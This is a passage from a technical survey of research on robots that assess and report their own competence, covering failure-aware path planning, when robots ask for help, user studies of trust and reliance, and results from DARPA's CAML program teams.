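Carrying on is best if p is below 7.5%, slowing down if p is between 7.5% and 18%, and taking the detour if p is higher. If the detour is closed, handing over is best once p passes 40%. Refusing makes sense if nobody is available to take over and a failure would take up far more time. If each failure took up 600 minutes, for example, driving slowly with p at 30% would take up 67 minutes on average.

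The robot's estimated probability of failure has to be accurate only near these thresholds. For example, the robot takes the same detour whether it forecasts a 20% or a 60% chance of failure, but it makes different choices at 5% and 10%.

Asking is different because the answer changes the probability. Suppose the only risk is a locked door, and someone who knows whether it is locked can answer in 2 minutes. Slowing down wouldn't help, so the robot's other options are to carry on or take the detour. If p is 12%, asking takes an expected 2 + 0.88 × 4 + 0.12 × 10.6, or 6.8 minutes, which is much less than either. If p is 3%, asking takes an expected 6.2 minutes and carrying on takes 5.8, so asking isn't worth the interruption.

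### Planning a route around expected failures

Rabiee and colleagues apply this rule to route planning in a method called competence-aware path planning via introspective perception (CPIP). Their paper acknowledges support from the National Science Foundation and a DARPA contract, without naming the DARPA program. Four of the five researchers, however, came from the two universities in Charles River Analytics' CAML project.

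CPIP's map is a set of places joined by edges, each with a travel time and a probability of success. The planner treats it as a stochastic shortest path problem, a Markov decision process with a goal, in which the aim is to get there at the lowest expected cost:

V(s) = min_a [C(s, a) + Σ_s′ T(s, a, s′) V(s′)]

V(s) is the expected cost of reaching the goal from state s, C is the cost of an action, and T is the probability of each next state. The cost of driving along an edge is its travel time. The drive can also end in a failure state, which the robot can leave only through a recovery action with its own cost. A predicted failure therefore raises an edge's expected cost. Suppose an edge takes 60 seconds, the robot gets stuck 10% of the time, and a person needs 300 seconds to move it to the far end. The edge then takes 90 seconds on average, so an 80-second route is better.

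Engineers specify the classes of failure but not their many causes. The paper uses two classes: catastrophic failures that end the task, such as collisions, and failures that a person can fix, such as stopping for an obstacle that isn't there.

Navigation failures are too rare to train a network on whole camera images, so CPIP works in two stages. An introspection network like IVOA's, which learns from plentiful automatic labels, first picks out image patches where the depth estimate is probably wrong. Two more networks then learn from the few recorded failures which of these patches lead to failure. One network takes all the patches in their original positions and the other takes one patch at a time. CPIP counts a warning only if both networks agree on it.

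Each drive along an edge updates the probability of failure there. CPIP stores this probability P as log odds, l = log(P/(1 − P)), and computes

l_t = log(q_t/(1 − q_t)) + l_{t−1} − l₀

where q_t is the networks' estimate from the images on drive t, and l₀ is the starting value. If a person has to intervene, a fixed constant replaces the networks' estimate.

Suppose the starting probability is 1% and the networks estimate 60% on the first drive. The stored probability becomes 60%. If they estimate 60% again on the second drive, it rises to 99.6%, because the formula treats the two drives as independent evidence. They are hardly independent, though, since networks that misjudge a shiny floor once will probably misjudge it again. Images count only when they produce a warning, so an uneventful drive doesn't lower the estimate. The robot also stops collecting evidence about an edge once the planner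 avoids it. A false alarm could therefore cause a needless detour indefinitely.

The researchers compared CPIP with a planner that counts past failures on each edge, testing both in places new to the robot. The failure counts below are calculated from the paper's figures for avoided failures.

| Test | Tasks | Tasks completed: CPIP | Tasks completed: counting planner | Failures: CPIP | Failures: counting planner |
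|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated car in a city | 100 | 97% | 83% | 3 | 17 |
| Real robot in a maze | 11 | 100% | 73% | 0 | 4 |
| Real robot on one floor of a building | 20 | 100% | 80% | 0 | 4 |

In the simulation, CPIP failed 3 times and the counting planner 17 times. That is an 82% reduction, which fits the paper's claim of more than 80% fewer failures than competence-aware planners without introspection. But the counting planner is the only planner of that kind in the experiments, and it does worst in a new place, because it has to fail on an edge before it can avoid it. After a year in one building it would have a long record, and CPIP's lead would probably shrink. The failures also came from things like plain and reflective surfaces, which introspection networks are good at recognizing.

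CPIP lost little time to needless detours in these tests. On tasks that both planners completed, its simulated car took the same time on average as one whose planner had the true failure probabilities. In the maze, CPIP took 4% longer than that ideal planner, and the counting planner took 22% longer. A single network that skipped the introspection step and learned to predict failures directly from whole images did about as well as CPIP in a familiar place but much worse in a new one.

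### Steering around unfamiliar parts of the image

CPIP chooses among routes on a map, but a robot also has to choose its path over the next few meters. Pohland and Tomlin (2024), in *Competency-Aware Planning for Probabilistically Safe Navigation Under Perception Uncertainty*, study this with a simulated lunar vehicle. Its perception network learned to recognize terrain such as craters, and in the tests it met astronauts, ladders and a habitat for the first time. (The paper names no funder.)

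The software divides the camera image into regions, removes each one in turn and has a network fill the gap. A poor match between the filled-in region and the real one suggests that the real region is unlike the training images, so that region gets a score near 0. The planner samples 128 paths, each six seconds long, and discards any that cross a region scoring below 0.8. It then picks the remaining path that makes the best progress toward the goal. If no path is left, the vehicle backs up and turns.

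They compared this with simpler controllers, including one without any scores and one that used a single score for the whole image. Each controller made ten runs in each of five scenarios. The paper reports the results as a summary and again by scenario, and for four of the six controllers the two don't agree, so the table gives both. (A run could include a collision and still reach the goal.)

| Scores used | Response to a low score | Reached goal: summary | Reached goal: scenario average | Collided: summary | Collided: scenario average |
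|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 62% | 62% | 70% | 70% |
| Whole image | Back up and turn | 10% | 10% | 4% | 4% |
| Regions | Back up and turn | 90% | 84% | 10% | 8% |
| Regions | Choose another path | 88% | 92% | 8% | 16% |
| Both | Back up and turn | 88% | 76% | 2% | 10% |
| Both | Choose another path | 100% | 92% | 4% | 14% |

In the summary, the last controller is clearly the best, but in the scenario figures it reached the goal no more often than the controller that used only regional scores. In both sets of figures, regional scores prevented most collisions while still letting the vehicle make progress.

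The whole-image score also prevented collisions, but 90% of runs timed out. When the task was to drive up to the habitat, the vehicle without any scores succeeded in all ten runs without a collision, while the vehicle with the whole-image score never arrived. A score for the whole image doesn't show where the unfamiliar object is, so the vehicle can't tell whether the object is in its way. The results also depend on how the vehicle responds to the scores. When it had to pass between two sets of ladders, the controller that used both scores but could only back up and turn timed out in all ten runs.

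Like other novelty detectors, this one can flag harmless things, while CPIP also learns from actual navigation failures. The lunar vehicle has no memory, so it can hit an obstacle that has left the camera's view.

### Learning how much autonomy to use

A robot can involve a person without handing over the task completely. *Learning to Optimize Autonomy in Competence-Aware Systems* (Basich, Svegliato and colleagues, 2020) defines four levels of autonomy, in which a person performs the action, approves it beforehand, watches and can override it, or isn't involved. For each action, the system chooses the level with the lowest expected cost, including the cost to the person. More autonomy can have a higher expected cost than asking first if the person often overrides the system. The system estimates the chances of approval, disapproval and override from the person's earlier responses, and it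 needs permission before it tries a level it isn't currently allowed to use. The National Science Foundation and the Alliance Innovation Lab, not CAML, supported the work.

In one simulated test, a delivery robot had to cross roads and open doors on a campus. Door colors meant different things in different buildings, so the robot had to learn from a person's responses which doors it was allowed to open. When it repeated the same trip, it at first asked for approval for 46% of its actions. By trip 150 it no longer asked for approval, and it performed 87.5% of its actions alone and left the rest to a person. This took about 275 responses, or about 375 when the trips varied. A simulated car learned to pass an obstacle in its lane with fewer than 60 responses. These tests didn't involve real people, whose answers may be less consistent than the method assumes.

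Basich and colleagues call the lowest-cost level of autonomy the system's "competence", but acknowledge that this describes the person and the machine together. The system learns what its supervisor will permit, which may differ from what it does well. If the supervisor trusts the system too much, they will approve actions they shouldn't, and the system will settle on too much autonomy.

A supervisor's answers can also seem random to the robot. Suppose it can open push doors but not pull doors, and its model doesn't distinguish them. A person who correctly approves only the push doors will appear inconsistent, so the robot will keep relying on help. A follow-up, *Improving Competence for Reliable Autonomy* (2020), treats such inconsistency as a sign that the model lacks a feature, and looks for one that separates the approvals from the disapprovals. This is another way to find conditions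 nobody listed, using a person's answers instead of recorded errors.

### Asking when several plans remain

A robot may be able to carry out every plan it is considering and still not know which one the person wants. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) presents KnowNo, a method for robots that plan with a language model. Suppose a person says "place the bowl in the microwave" when a metal bowl and a plastic bowl are on the counter. The model writes up to four possible next steps, and the software adds "an option not listed here". The model then scores each option, and conformal prediction sets a cutoff from 400 labeled examples. The robot carries out the option if only one passes and asks the person to choose if several do.

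The method guarantees a chosen success rate, provided that the person answers correctly, the software has described the scene correctly and the robot can carry out the plan. For a task of several steps, it scores each example by its least confident step, so the guarantee covers the whole task. (The National Science Foundation and the Office of Naval Research paid for part of this work.)

A robot arm using KnowNo, with a target success rate of 75%, sorted toy food according to a person's tastes. It chose the right plans in 76% of 50 trials and completed the task in 74%, compared with 38% without help. But it asked for help at 58% of steps and in 92% of trials. A simpler rule, which adds options until their scores reach a set total, needed help at 72% of steps and in every trial. The guarantee still holds with a weaker language model, but the robot asks for help more often. In a kitchen task,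 switching from Google's PaLM 2 to GPT-3.5 raised the share of cases that needed help from 67% to 86%.

In the kitchen, the robot chose the right plan 87% of the time but completed only 76% of tasks, and the 11-point gap came from failures in carrying out good plans. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) addresses this gap. The robot's policy proposes ten sequences of movements. A world model predicts the outcome of each, and a vision-language model describes the outcomes in words. The software then scores these descriptions, along with "none of the above", against the instruction. If only one outcome passes a cutoff, the robot acts, and if several pass, it asks for clarification. If only "none of the above" passes, it asks a person to correct its movements and trains on the corrections.

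When the robot had to put a cup in one of two bins, people intervened in 6% of time steps, compared with 10% when a person stepped in at will and 16% when the robot asked for help whenever several versions of its policy disagreed. In a harder task, inserting a block, the figures were 5%, 6% and 26%. Yuan and colleagues count a question as one step, however long the person takes to answer, so the small lead over stepping in at will on the block task might disappear if they counted answering time.

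### Too many questions, or too few

When Yuan and colleagues had the model reason step by step before scoring the options, it often found ambiguity where there was none, and some versions of the robot asked a question nearly every time.

In *INSIGHT*, Karli, Shangguan and Fitzgerald (2025) measured how often a robot arm, controlled by a vision-language-action model in a toy kitchen, asked for help it didn't need. They trained small networks to predict from the model's uncertainty when the arm needed help. One network learned from an expert's label for every step, and another only from whether each run succeeded. They compared these networks with a conformal threshold on the model's uncertainty, set to miss at most 20% of the steps that needed help.

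| Method | Requests that were needed | Needed requests that the robot made |
|---|---|---|
| Network with a label for every step | 80% | 78% |
| Network with a label for every run | 85% | 19% |
| Conformal threshold | 32% | 82% |

About two thirds of the conformal method's requests were unnecessary. By the expected-cost rule, they are still worthwhile if a failure is more than about three times as bad as an interruption, so the method might suit a robot handling chemicals but not one moving toy vegetables. For the network with a label for every step, a failure has to be only 1.25 times as bad. But somebody has to label every step, and whether a movement helps the task is partly a matter of opinion. All the methods did worse when the objects or their positions changed.

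Language models without such a mechanism may ask for clarification too rarely. *Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration* (2026) measured how often models asked for it when a partner told them which piece to place. With images, GPT-5 asked in 16.7% of turns, the newer GPT-5.5 in 6.2% and GPT-4.1 in 3.5%. The models asked more often when their estimates were spread over more pieces, so their uncertainty affected their behavior.

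The wording of a question also affects its value. Terashima, Yano and Tamukoh (2026) point out in *Adaptive Question Generation for Ambiguous Robot Instructions* that questions chosen only to narrow down the options quickly can be hard to answer, which leads to wrong answers and further questions. They therefore also consider how easily a person can answer. KnowNo's guarantee assumes that every answer is right. The kitchen robot asked in 67% of cases, so if people chose the wrong option one time in ten, its success rate would fall by up to about 7 percentage points.

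## Do people decide better when a machine reports its competence?

An accurate competence statement doesn't help an operator who misreads or ignores it. *Metrics for Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment and Communication of Proficiency in Human-Robot Teams* (Norton, 2022) divides the exchange into four stages that researchers can measure separately: the robot assesses its competence, the robot communicates the result, the person understands it, and the robot works out what the person intends. DARPA's evaluation of CAML stopped at communication, but a few small experiments have measured what people do with the reports.

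### Reliance and trust

Appropriate reliance means using a machine when it will succeed and not using it when it will fail. Over-reliance is using a machine that fails, and under-reliance is doing a job oneself that the machine would have done well.

Suppose a robot would complete 80 of 100 trips. One operator sends it every time and gets 20 failures. Another sends it on 60 trips, 58 of which succeed, and does the other 40 by hand. The second operator makes 24 wrong calls, more than the first operator's 20, because 2 trips failed and the robot could have completed 22 of those done by hand. But if a failure loses 10 points and a trip by hand loses 2, the first operator loses 200 points and the second loses 100. So counting wrong calls is not enough, because the two kinds are rarely equally bad.

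Trust is a psychological state, a willingness to depend on someone or something after considering its qualities. Researchers usually measure it with a questionnaire. Either of these operators might give the robot four out of five, so the rating doesn't show which of them uses the robot well. A rise in trust is an improvement only if people trusted the machine too little before.

### Craters, debris and five labels

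The best-known test of how competence reports affect people is *Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance* (Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed, 2022), from the Colorado group behind outcome assessment. The group recruited 155 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each person had to get a simulated robot across a grid about 30 squares long. Hitting a crater ended the task, and debris could knock the robot off course when it was driving itself. The map showed only the obstacles near the robot and the areas it had already explored. At any time, the person could let the robot drive, steer it by hand or abort the mission.

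Before each task the software ran 100 simulations, computed the outcome score and turned it into one of five labels, from "very bad" to "very good". The screen then showed a sentence such as "the green robot has good confidence in navigating to the goal". Some people got these informed reports, while others got reports with a label that the software picked at random. Everyone also did a set of tasks with no reports. Separately, some people had a robot that followed its best policy, and others had one that made a random move about half the time. The researchers didn't tell people which kind of robot or report they had.

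Teams lost the robot in a crater less often with informed reports than with no reports. They also aborted more missions, probably because a poor report warned them that the task was hard.

Under the payment rules, participants began each task with 5 bonus points and lost all 5 if the robot failed, 3 if they aborted and 0.1 for each move they made by hand. Aborting was therefore better than letting the robot drive if its chance of failure was above 60%, and steering it across all 30 squares lost as many points as aborting. But an aborted mission doesn't reach the goal. The researchers tested successes, failures and aborts together, so their test doesn't show whether more missions succeeded.

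The paper also overstates the effect. It reports a Cramér's V of 0.22, on a scale from 0 (no association) to 1, and calls it moderate, but its test statistic, from 904 tasks, implies about 0.15. The result is less certain than it looks because the test treated the tasks as independent, although each person did about eight. Whether the robot drove well made a bigger difference to outcomes, with a V of 0.35.

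Informed reports had little effect on how much people said they trusted the robot. People rated its capability and reliability slightly higher with informed reports than with none, but neither difference was statistically significant (p = 0.06 and p = 0.25). By comparison, they rated a robot that drove well about one standard deviation higher than one that drove badly. Conlon and colleagues suggest that the questionnaire, which asks about performance, may not have measured what people thought of the robot's self-assessments.

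The reports did change who drove. To measure this, the researchers used

control proportion = (robot's moves − person's moves) / (robot's moves + person's moves)

If the robot makes 25 moves and the person makes 5, the result is 0.67. People steered much more when the label was "bad" or "very bad" than when it was "good" or "very good", but they still let the robot drive for part of some tasks with poor labels.

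This pattern is evidence that people follow reports, but not that they rely on the robot appropriately. It also appeared when the analysis included random labels, and the researchers note that people tended to follow a report whether or not it was accurate. Their charts show both informed and random labels, but they left the random labels out of the tests on outcomes and trust. So they didn't test whether missions went better with informed labels than with random ones, and some of the drop in failures could have come from any label that made people more careful.

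The informed reports may not have been very accurate either. According to the paper, the simulations used the robot's best policy. If this was also true of the robots that made random moves half the time, their reports described better driving than participants saw on the screen, and the study would have understated how much a good report can help.

A second paper, *I'm Confident This Will End Poorly* (Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed, 2022), reports better performance, better-informed choices of who should drive, and increased trust. The project's page, *Evaluating the impacts of a priori robot competency assessments on human decision-making*, lists both papers under the same 155-person study, so the second doesn't independently confirm the first. The second paper's claim about trust is also stronger than the first paper's tests support.

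Israelsen had already run a user study for his 2019 doctoral dissertation, in which people supervised a delivery task with or without the machine's self-confidence reports. Trust was slightly higher with the reports, and Conlon and colleagues describe the results for trust and performance as promising but preliminary. Israelsen and colleagues cite these studies, among others, as evidence that their framework has "clear benefits". The reports plausibly improve decisions, but the effects are too small to call the benefits clear.

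The 2022 crater paper acknowledges no DARPA funding, but Draper, an engineering laboratory that worked with the Colorado group, says CAML supported their joint research on how autonomous systems assess themselves.

### Five seconds to decide

In the crater task, people could watch the robot and change their minds. *Self-assessment in machines boosts human Trust* (2025), from HRL Laboratories in California, describes a task that gave people much less time. Participants worked with an image classifier on 50 pictures of things such as cats, ships and airplanes. For each picture, the screen showed either "I Need Assistance" or "I Do Not Need Assistance", and the participant had five seconds to decide whether to step in and type a label. The classifier's own label and confidence appeared only afterwards.

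To measure reliance directly, the scoring gave a team 100 points for a picture if the person stepped in when the classifier was wrong or stayed out when it was right, and nothing otherwise. The classifier was right 80% of the time, so someone who never stepped in would average about 80 points per picture, and someone who labeled every picture would average about 20. Someone who stepped in whenever the classifier was wrong, and only then, would average 100.

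Each person worked with two versions of the machine that were equally good at labeling pictures. One used its softmax score to decide when to ask for help, and the other used a second network trained to predict whether the label was right. The second network raised reported trust by about 40% and team performance by about 5%. Since the labels were no better, the extra trust must come from requests for help and displayed confidence that better matched the machine's mistakes.

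The experiment had only two rounds of eight people, all recruited at the laboratory that built the system. The researchers also chose clear pictures of single objects, which a person can label almost without error. An operator looking at a dark, blurred camera feed may be no better than the machine, so asking the operator for help would be less useful.

In the first round, the machine asked for help when its confidence was below a threshold, initially 50%. The threshold dropped by 5 points each time the person ignored a request and rose by 5 each time the person stepped in unasked. This suits a partner who ignores requests because they are unnecessary, but it is risky if the partner trusts the machine too much, because they will ignore necessary requests as well and then get fewer of them.

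### A number, a word, a condition, an explanation or an update

A number is the most precise way to report competence, and an operator who knows the costs can apply the expected-cost rule to it, though few people will do that calculation under pressure. Little evidence shows that seeing numbers changes what people think of a machine. The HRL researchers modeled their task on a 2021 study by Ingram and colleagues, in which displaying a classifier's confidence did not raise trust. Trust depended mostly on the classifier's accuracy. The HRL team suspects that the display did not raise trust because it showed only softmax scores.

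The evidence is best for verbal labels, which changed who drove in the crater study. But words have no fixed meaning. Conlon's group used the same five words in the 2022 study and in the 2024 demonstration described in *Event-triggered robot self-assessment to aid in autonomy adjustment*, with different cutoffs. The table rescales the 2022 scores to run from 0 to 1 so the two can be compared.

| Label | Score in the 2022 study (rescaled) | Score in the 2024 demonstration |
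|---|---|---|
| Very bad | 0 to 0.125 | 0 to 0.25 |
| Bad | 0.125 to 0.375 | 0.25 to 0.4 |
| Fair | 0.375 to 0.625 | 0.4 to 0.6 |
| Good | 0.625 to 0.875 | 0.6 to 0.75 |
| Very good | 0.875 to 1 | 0.75 to 1 |

A score of 0.2 would be "bad" under one set of cutoffs and "very bad" under the other, and 0.8 would be "good" under one and "very good" under the other. The scores aren't probabilities of success, so an operator can't assume that "good" means success eight times out of ten. Designers can reduce the problem by keeping the cutoffs constant, training operators on them and showing how often the machine has succeeded in past use when it reported each word.

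A central part of DARPA's request was that machines report how conditions affect their competence, but neither the crater study nor the HRL study tested a report such as "worse in the dark". The HRL task shows what such a report might add. The classifier was right about only half of the airplanes but 99% of the ships. If a wrong label loses 10 points and stepping in loses 2, an operator who knew these rates would label every airplane and leave every ship to the machine. The operator could learn this rule before starting and apply it at a glance. Such a report is probably the most useful form for someone with little time, but this conclusion comes from arithmetic, and these experiments did not show that people remember and apply such rules under pressure.

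Explanations can make people's judgments worse. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers and colleagues, 2025), people estimated how likely a language model's answers were to be right. They overestimated the accuracy when they read the model's ordinary explanations, and longer explanations made them more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. When the researchers reworded the explanations to reflect the model's internal confidence, the estimates became more accurate. Hedged wording can therefore help if it reflects a confidence that tracks how often the model is right. The study used written answers that people could read at leisure, so it applies only indirectly to robots, but people could easily mistake a robot's fluent account of its plan for evidence that the plan will work.

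The evidence that updates during the task help people is a demonstration. In ten runs with a real wheeled robot, the researchers put a cardboard box in its path. The robot stopped, reassessed and reported "very bad confidence", and the supervisor steered it around the box. Once the robot had control again, it reported "very good confidence" and finished the route. The supervisor was the first author, who knew how the system worked, so the runs show that the parts work together but not that other people would make good decisions using the system. *Competency self-assessment for a learning-based autonomous aircraft system* (Conlon, 2025) argues that competence reports on uncrewed aircraft would help operators, but it does not measure that benefit either.

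Frequent updates can also increase people's workload. The HRL researchers cite earlier work in which constantly monitoring such information had this effect. They also describe a method by Fukuchi and Yamada (2023) that shows a confidence cue only when it is likely to improve the person's decision about whether to rely on the machine. The method used fewer cues and still avoided over- and under-reliance.

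### From online games to an operator's console

When a robot doesn't report its competence, an operator has to judge it by watching, and people differ in how they do this. Jiang, Sikka and colleagues (2026), in *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, had 27 people supervise a simulated robot exploring four tunnels. The runs were recordings, so everyone saw the same behavior. Each person could step in once per tunnel by giving the robot a point to drive to. The researchers had designed each run so that the robot eventually got stuck.

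The 11 novices stepped in significantly earlier than the 11 people with intermediate experience and the five experienced operators, who gave the robot more time to solve its own problems. The analysis treated all 108 interventions as independent, although each person made four, so the published figures overstate how certain the differences are. Novices reacted to visible signs, such as the robot stalling or coming close to a wall. Some of these early interventions may have been sensible, but the robot also got through some delays without help, and a novice who stepped in during one of those had used up the only intervention. A report that the robot usually gets past such a spot alone could give a novice a reason to wait. Jiang and colleagues conclude that operators need to be able to step in when they choose, and that robots should also ask for help.

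They also cite a 2022 study by Conlon's group as showing that novices ignored the robot's confidence levels. That is hard to reconcile with the crater study, in which people tended to follow even random labels, though that study doesn't break down its results by expertise. So it is unclear whether beginners rely on these reports too much or too little, and the answer would change how designers should word them.

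For an operator with only seconds to act, these results favor a plain request over a number or a paragraph. They also favor doing most of the thinking before the mission, when the operator can learn the conditions in which the machine does badly and decide what to do in each. During the mission, the machine can then interrupt only when its forecast changes. A reassessment as slow as the one in the 2024 simulations would arrive too late. Since people tend to follow the rating they see, a mistaken "very good" could do more harm than no report.

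The online and laboratory studies support only part of this: they are good evidence that a short label or request can influence what untrained people do. In the crater study, though, people lost only a few bonus points for a failure, had nothing else to do, and dealt with the robot for about eight short tasks each. Over months of use, an operator would learn how often the reports were right, might stop reading them after a run of false alarms, and might have several machines to watch. *Evaluating a Competency-Aware Robot for an Autonomous Exploration Mission*, another of Conlon's project pages, describes a study closer to these conditions, in which 21 people divided their attention between other tasks and a real ground robot that forecast its competence and updated the forecast. The page doesn't give the results.

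## What did the program demonstrate before it ended?

DARPA left operators' reactions out of its evaluation and asked only whether a machine's statements about its competence were accurate. The program divided that question into four measures. As an example, take a driverless car whose software reports that, in rain at night, the car brakes late and detects 90% of obstacles in time. (The car and its figures are invented.)

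- **Coverage** is the share of influential conditions that the system has found. If wet leaves affect the car as much as rain and darkness do, and the software has found only rain and darkness, its coverage is two out of three.
- **Correctness** is whether the system knows what effect the conditions have, or which strategy they lead to. The report is correct if the car really does brake late in rain at night.
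- **Fidelity** is whether the predicted level of performance is accurate. If the car detects only 72% of obstacles in time, the 90% was a poor forecast.
- **Reliability** is whether the machine keeps to the level it stated. To stay at 90% in a cloudburst, the car may have to slow down or hand over control.

Planer and Sierchio, who worked on MindfuL at BAE Systems, published scores from the program's second year. Some of their working definitions differ from the general ones.

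| Measure | BAE's working definition | Second-year score |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | How well the system identifies the conditions that control competence | Over 95% |
| Correctness | Share of trials in which the system predicted the right strategy | 90%, or 100% when it predicted a distribution of strategies |
| Fidelity | How often an estimate falls within the expected performance band, using the Brier score | 80%, or 99% with finer conditions |
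| Reliability | How often the machine meets requirements that the operator sets | None given |

BAE's correctness measure covers only predictions of strategy, where a strategy is a group of similar activation patterns inside a neural network. A system could predict the right group every time without having learned that rain makes the car brake late. BAE measured reliability against the operator's competence standard instead of the machine's own statement. A car that reports 90% competence and achieves 90% is reliable in the general sense, but it fails BAE's test if the operator requires 99%.

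### BAE's scores on simulated images

The team generated 80,000 images in Gazebo, a robot simulator, under conditions that included rain, snow, dusk and night. It used half of them to train a network to estimate the distance from a simulated self-driving car to obstacles. The car had to maneuver if an obstacle was within eight meters.

BAE developed the system, and BAE employees reported the results in a two-page paper. For details of the system and its evaluation, they refer readers to a talk and two posters at workshops on naval uses of machine learning. They don't mention any check of the results by DARPA or another team.

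BAE's engineers could score coverage because they set the weather and the light themselves and could compare the conditions the system found with the ones they had put in. Nobody has a list of the conditions on real roads. If coverage is a share of conditions and there were 20 or fewer, a score above 95% means that the system found them all. Planer and Sierchio don't say how many there were. They also don't mention a penalty for false finds. Without one, a system that named every feature of the weather would score 100%.

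Correctness rose from 90% to 100% when the system could predict a mix of strategies. If the network uses one strategy on 90 of 100 dark images and another on the remaining 10, a system that always predicts the common strategy is right 90 times, while a forecast of "90% one, 10% the other" matches the whole set. Both scores reflect the same knowledge, and an operator still can't tell which ten images will get the less common strategy. Another 100 dark images could easily include 7 or 13 such cases, so a perfect score requires some tolerance, which the paper doesn't specify.

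Planer and Sierchio attribute the mix to the network's "intrinsic variability". But a trained network of this kind normally gives the same output for the same image, so the variation probably comes from differences among images that share a description. This means the description leaves out something that affects the network.

Fidelity rose from 80% for statements about a few broad combinations of conditions to 99% for separate estimates that used all the detail in MindfuL's topics. These topics are the mixtures of visual patterns that serve as its conditions. A broad summary can be right on average but wrong for each condition it covers, as with the day and night images that shared one confidence score, and separate estimates fix this problem.

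An operator, however, would read the summary rather than a list of topic proportions. DARPA wanted statements in human terms, so the 80% figure is a closer measure of what the agency requested.

The 99% may also be too high. Planer and Sierchio measured the network's competence on its training images and don't specify whether the scores come from the other 40,000. This mattered for Allen's earlier version of MindfuL, whose predictions were far less accurate on test images than on training images. Finer conditions make this kind of memorization easier because each estimate is based on fewer images.

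The definition of fidelity is also unclear, because the Brier score is an average squared error, not the share of estimates that fall within a band. If BAE's fidelity is 100% minus the Brier score, a forecaster can score high by always giving the same answer. One who always answers "50%" gets 75%. One who always answers "96%" for a classifier that is right 96% of the time, as Allen's was on its training images, gets 96%.

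Finer conditions are more clearly useful for reliability, because the machine can act on them even if no person reads them. Suppose an operator requires the car to detect 99% of obstacles in time when it is sunny. The car misses 0.2% of obstacles in half of the sunny scenes and 3% in the other half, where the sun is low, so it misses 1.6% overall, more than the 1% allowed. A system that can detect only that it is sunny would have to hand over all sunny driving, while one that can also recognize low sun could hand over just that half and miss only 0.2% of obstacles in the rest.

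BAE's software is supposed to make such suggestions to the operator or directly to the network. The paper gives the trigger as a likelihood of failure above 99%, which would let the car continue with a 98% chance of failing to detect an obstacle. The intended trigger was probably a likelihood of success below 99%. The paper lists reliability as a focus of further work, which may explain why it gives no reliability score.

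### What the other teams published

BAE could measure coverage, the share of the true conditions found, because it controlled the simulated weather. SRI had no list of the true conditions for its learned StarCraft II agent, so Sequeira and colleagues looked for the conditions that control competence by grouping battles with similar interestingness scores. Their findings plausibly describe what the agent did, but nobody can calculate their coverage. SRI came closest to testing correctness with the scripted "expert", whose rules the researchers knew and whose behavior their formulas described well. SRI's published tests used games and a simulated one-legged robot.

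Raytheon BBN's main public account of its project is the January 2020 announcement, which describes a planned search and rescue simulation and includes no results. No description of Teledyne's method seems to be publicly available. The company may have published under titles that don't mention the program, or not at all.

Charles River Analytics, which had a contract outside the widely reported four, described its experiments in more detail. According to the company's *Scientists Teach Artificial Intelligence Agents to Know Their Own Strengths*, the team began by training an agent on slippery and normal surfaces in MiniGrid, a simple grid world for testing agents. The agent learned to stay well clear of obstacles where it might slip and to take the shortest path elsewhere.

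The team then tried to recover these strategies from the agent's paths alone, and reports that the paths fell into clusters that matched different strategies. A method that needs only observed behavior would work with software whose internals are secret, which is common in military equipment. But this was an easy case, because the researchers had created the difference in behavior themselves by changing the surface. An agent with five overlapping strategies, none with a known cause, would be a much harder test.

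The company's software, ALPACA, builds probabilistic causal models from such clusters. These models represent how one factor changes the likelihood of another, and ALPACA uses them to write competence statements. The plan was to move from the grid to AirSim, a simulator for drones and cars, and then to the Campus Jackal, a wheeled outdoor robot. Charles River Analytics writes on its project page that the Jackal uses ALPACA to navigate a university campus, but it gives no distances, failure rates or comparison with a robot that lacks the software. Its partner, UT Austin, published figures for real robots, but they cover introspective perception and route planning, not ALPACA's competence statements.

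Contract numbers suggest that the program had at least six main contracts, more than the four awards reported in the trade press. Charles River's contract is HR001120C0031. The rover study by Conlon and colleagues acknowledges the next number, HR001120C0032, and Draper has named CAML as supporting its work with the Colorado group. G2Xchange, a commercial contract database, lists HR001120C0033 under the program's name without showing the contractor. That contract may belong to BAE or Teledyne, which signed in October 2019, at the start of the government's 2020 fiscal year. Smaller sums went to universities. Arizona Board of Regents' *Competency-Aware Machine Learning (CAML) project* lists $135,030 from DARPA for work between January 2021 and November 2022.

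Draper and the Colorado group came closest to a military mission, though only in simulation. Conlon's 2025 paper on competence reports for aircraft, co-written with Draper researchers, describes a small uncrewed aircraft that surveys several targets in changing wind. Soldiers train for only ten days on the Raven, a small drone of this kind, so they may not know how it behaves in bad weather.

The aircraft's software learns a world model from flights with random actions. To steer, it simulates many random sequences of actions in the model, ranks them with a reward function and usually carries out only the first action of the best one before planning again. It uses the same model to estimate its chance of meeting the supervisor's targets, so an error in the model, such as underestimating gusts, could cause both a bad maneuver and an overconfident forecast. The researchers report that the forecasts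 captured changes in the aircraft's ability to achieve its mission. They end by discussing the challenges of applying the method to live aircraft.

### Demonstrations on military platforms

On the original timetable, the research phase would have ended in autumn 2022, followed by a year of demonstrations on military platforms. According to StratML's copy of the solicitation, that year was meant to validate that the systems were useful in operations relevant to defense missions.

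The table shows how far each team's published results came toward that goal.

| Team | Most realistic test with a published result | Published scores on the four measures |
|---|---|---|
| BAE Systems | Images from a simulated car | Three of four |
| SRI International | StarCraft II and a simulated one-legged robot | None known |
| Raytheon BBN | None known | None known |
| Teledyne | None known | None known |
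| Charles River, UMass Amherst and UT Austin | Wheeled robots on a campus and indoors (UT Austin's perception work) | None known |
| Colorado and Draper | Simulated rover and aircraft | None known |

None of these tests used a military platform, though BAE had the most specific plans for one. In July 2020, BAE scientist Julia Filiberti told Avionics International that the company was pursuing navigation for ground vehicles, convoys that follow a leader, and target recognition in satellite images. BAE also expected to finish software that could monitor several sensor streams at once, as well as other onboard learning systems, within the year.

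BAE had designed MindfuL for vehicles with little room for computers. Filiberti said that its memory reduced the space needed to store video at least 40,000-fold, and that a year of video at 55 megabytes per second would take up less than two terabytes. A year of such video is about 1,700 terabytes, so a 40,000-fold reduction would leave only about 43 gigabytes.

She also said that MindfuL needed access to the other learning system only during training, and afterwards needed only the same sensor data. This would make it much easier to install on a vehicle whose software BAE didn't write. The version that Planer and Sierchio described two years later gives up some of this advantage, because it checks whether the network is using an unusual strategy for the conditions, which requires the network's activations while the vehicle is running.

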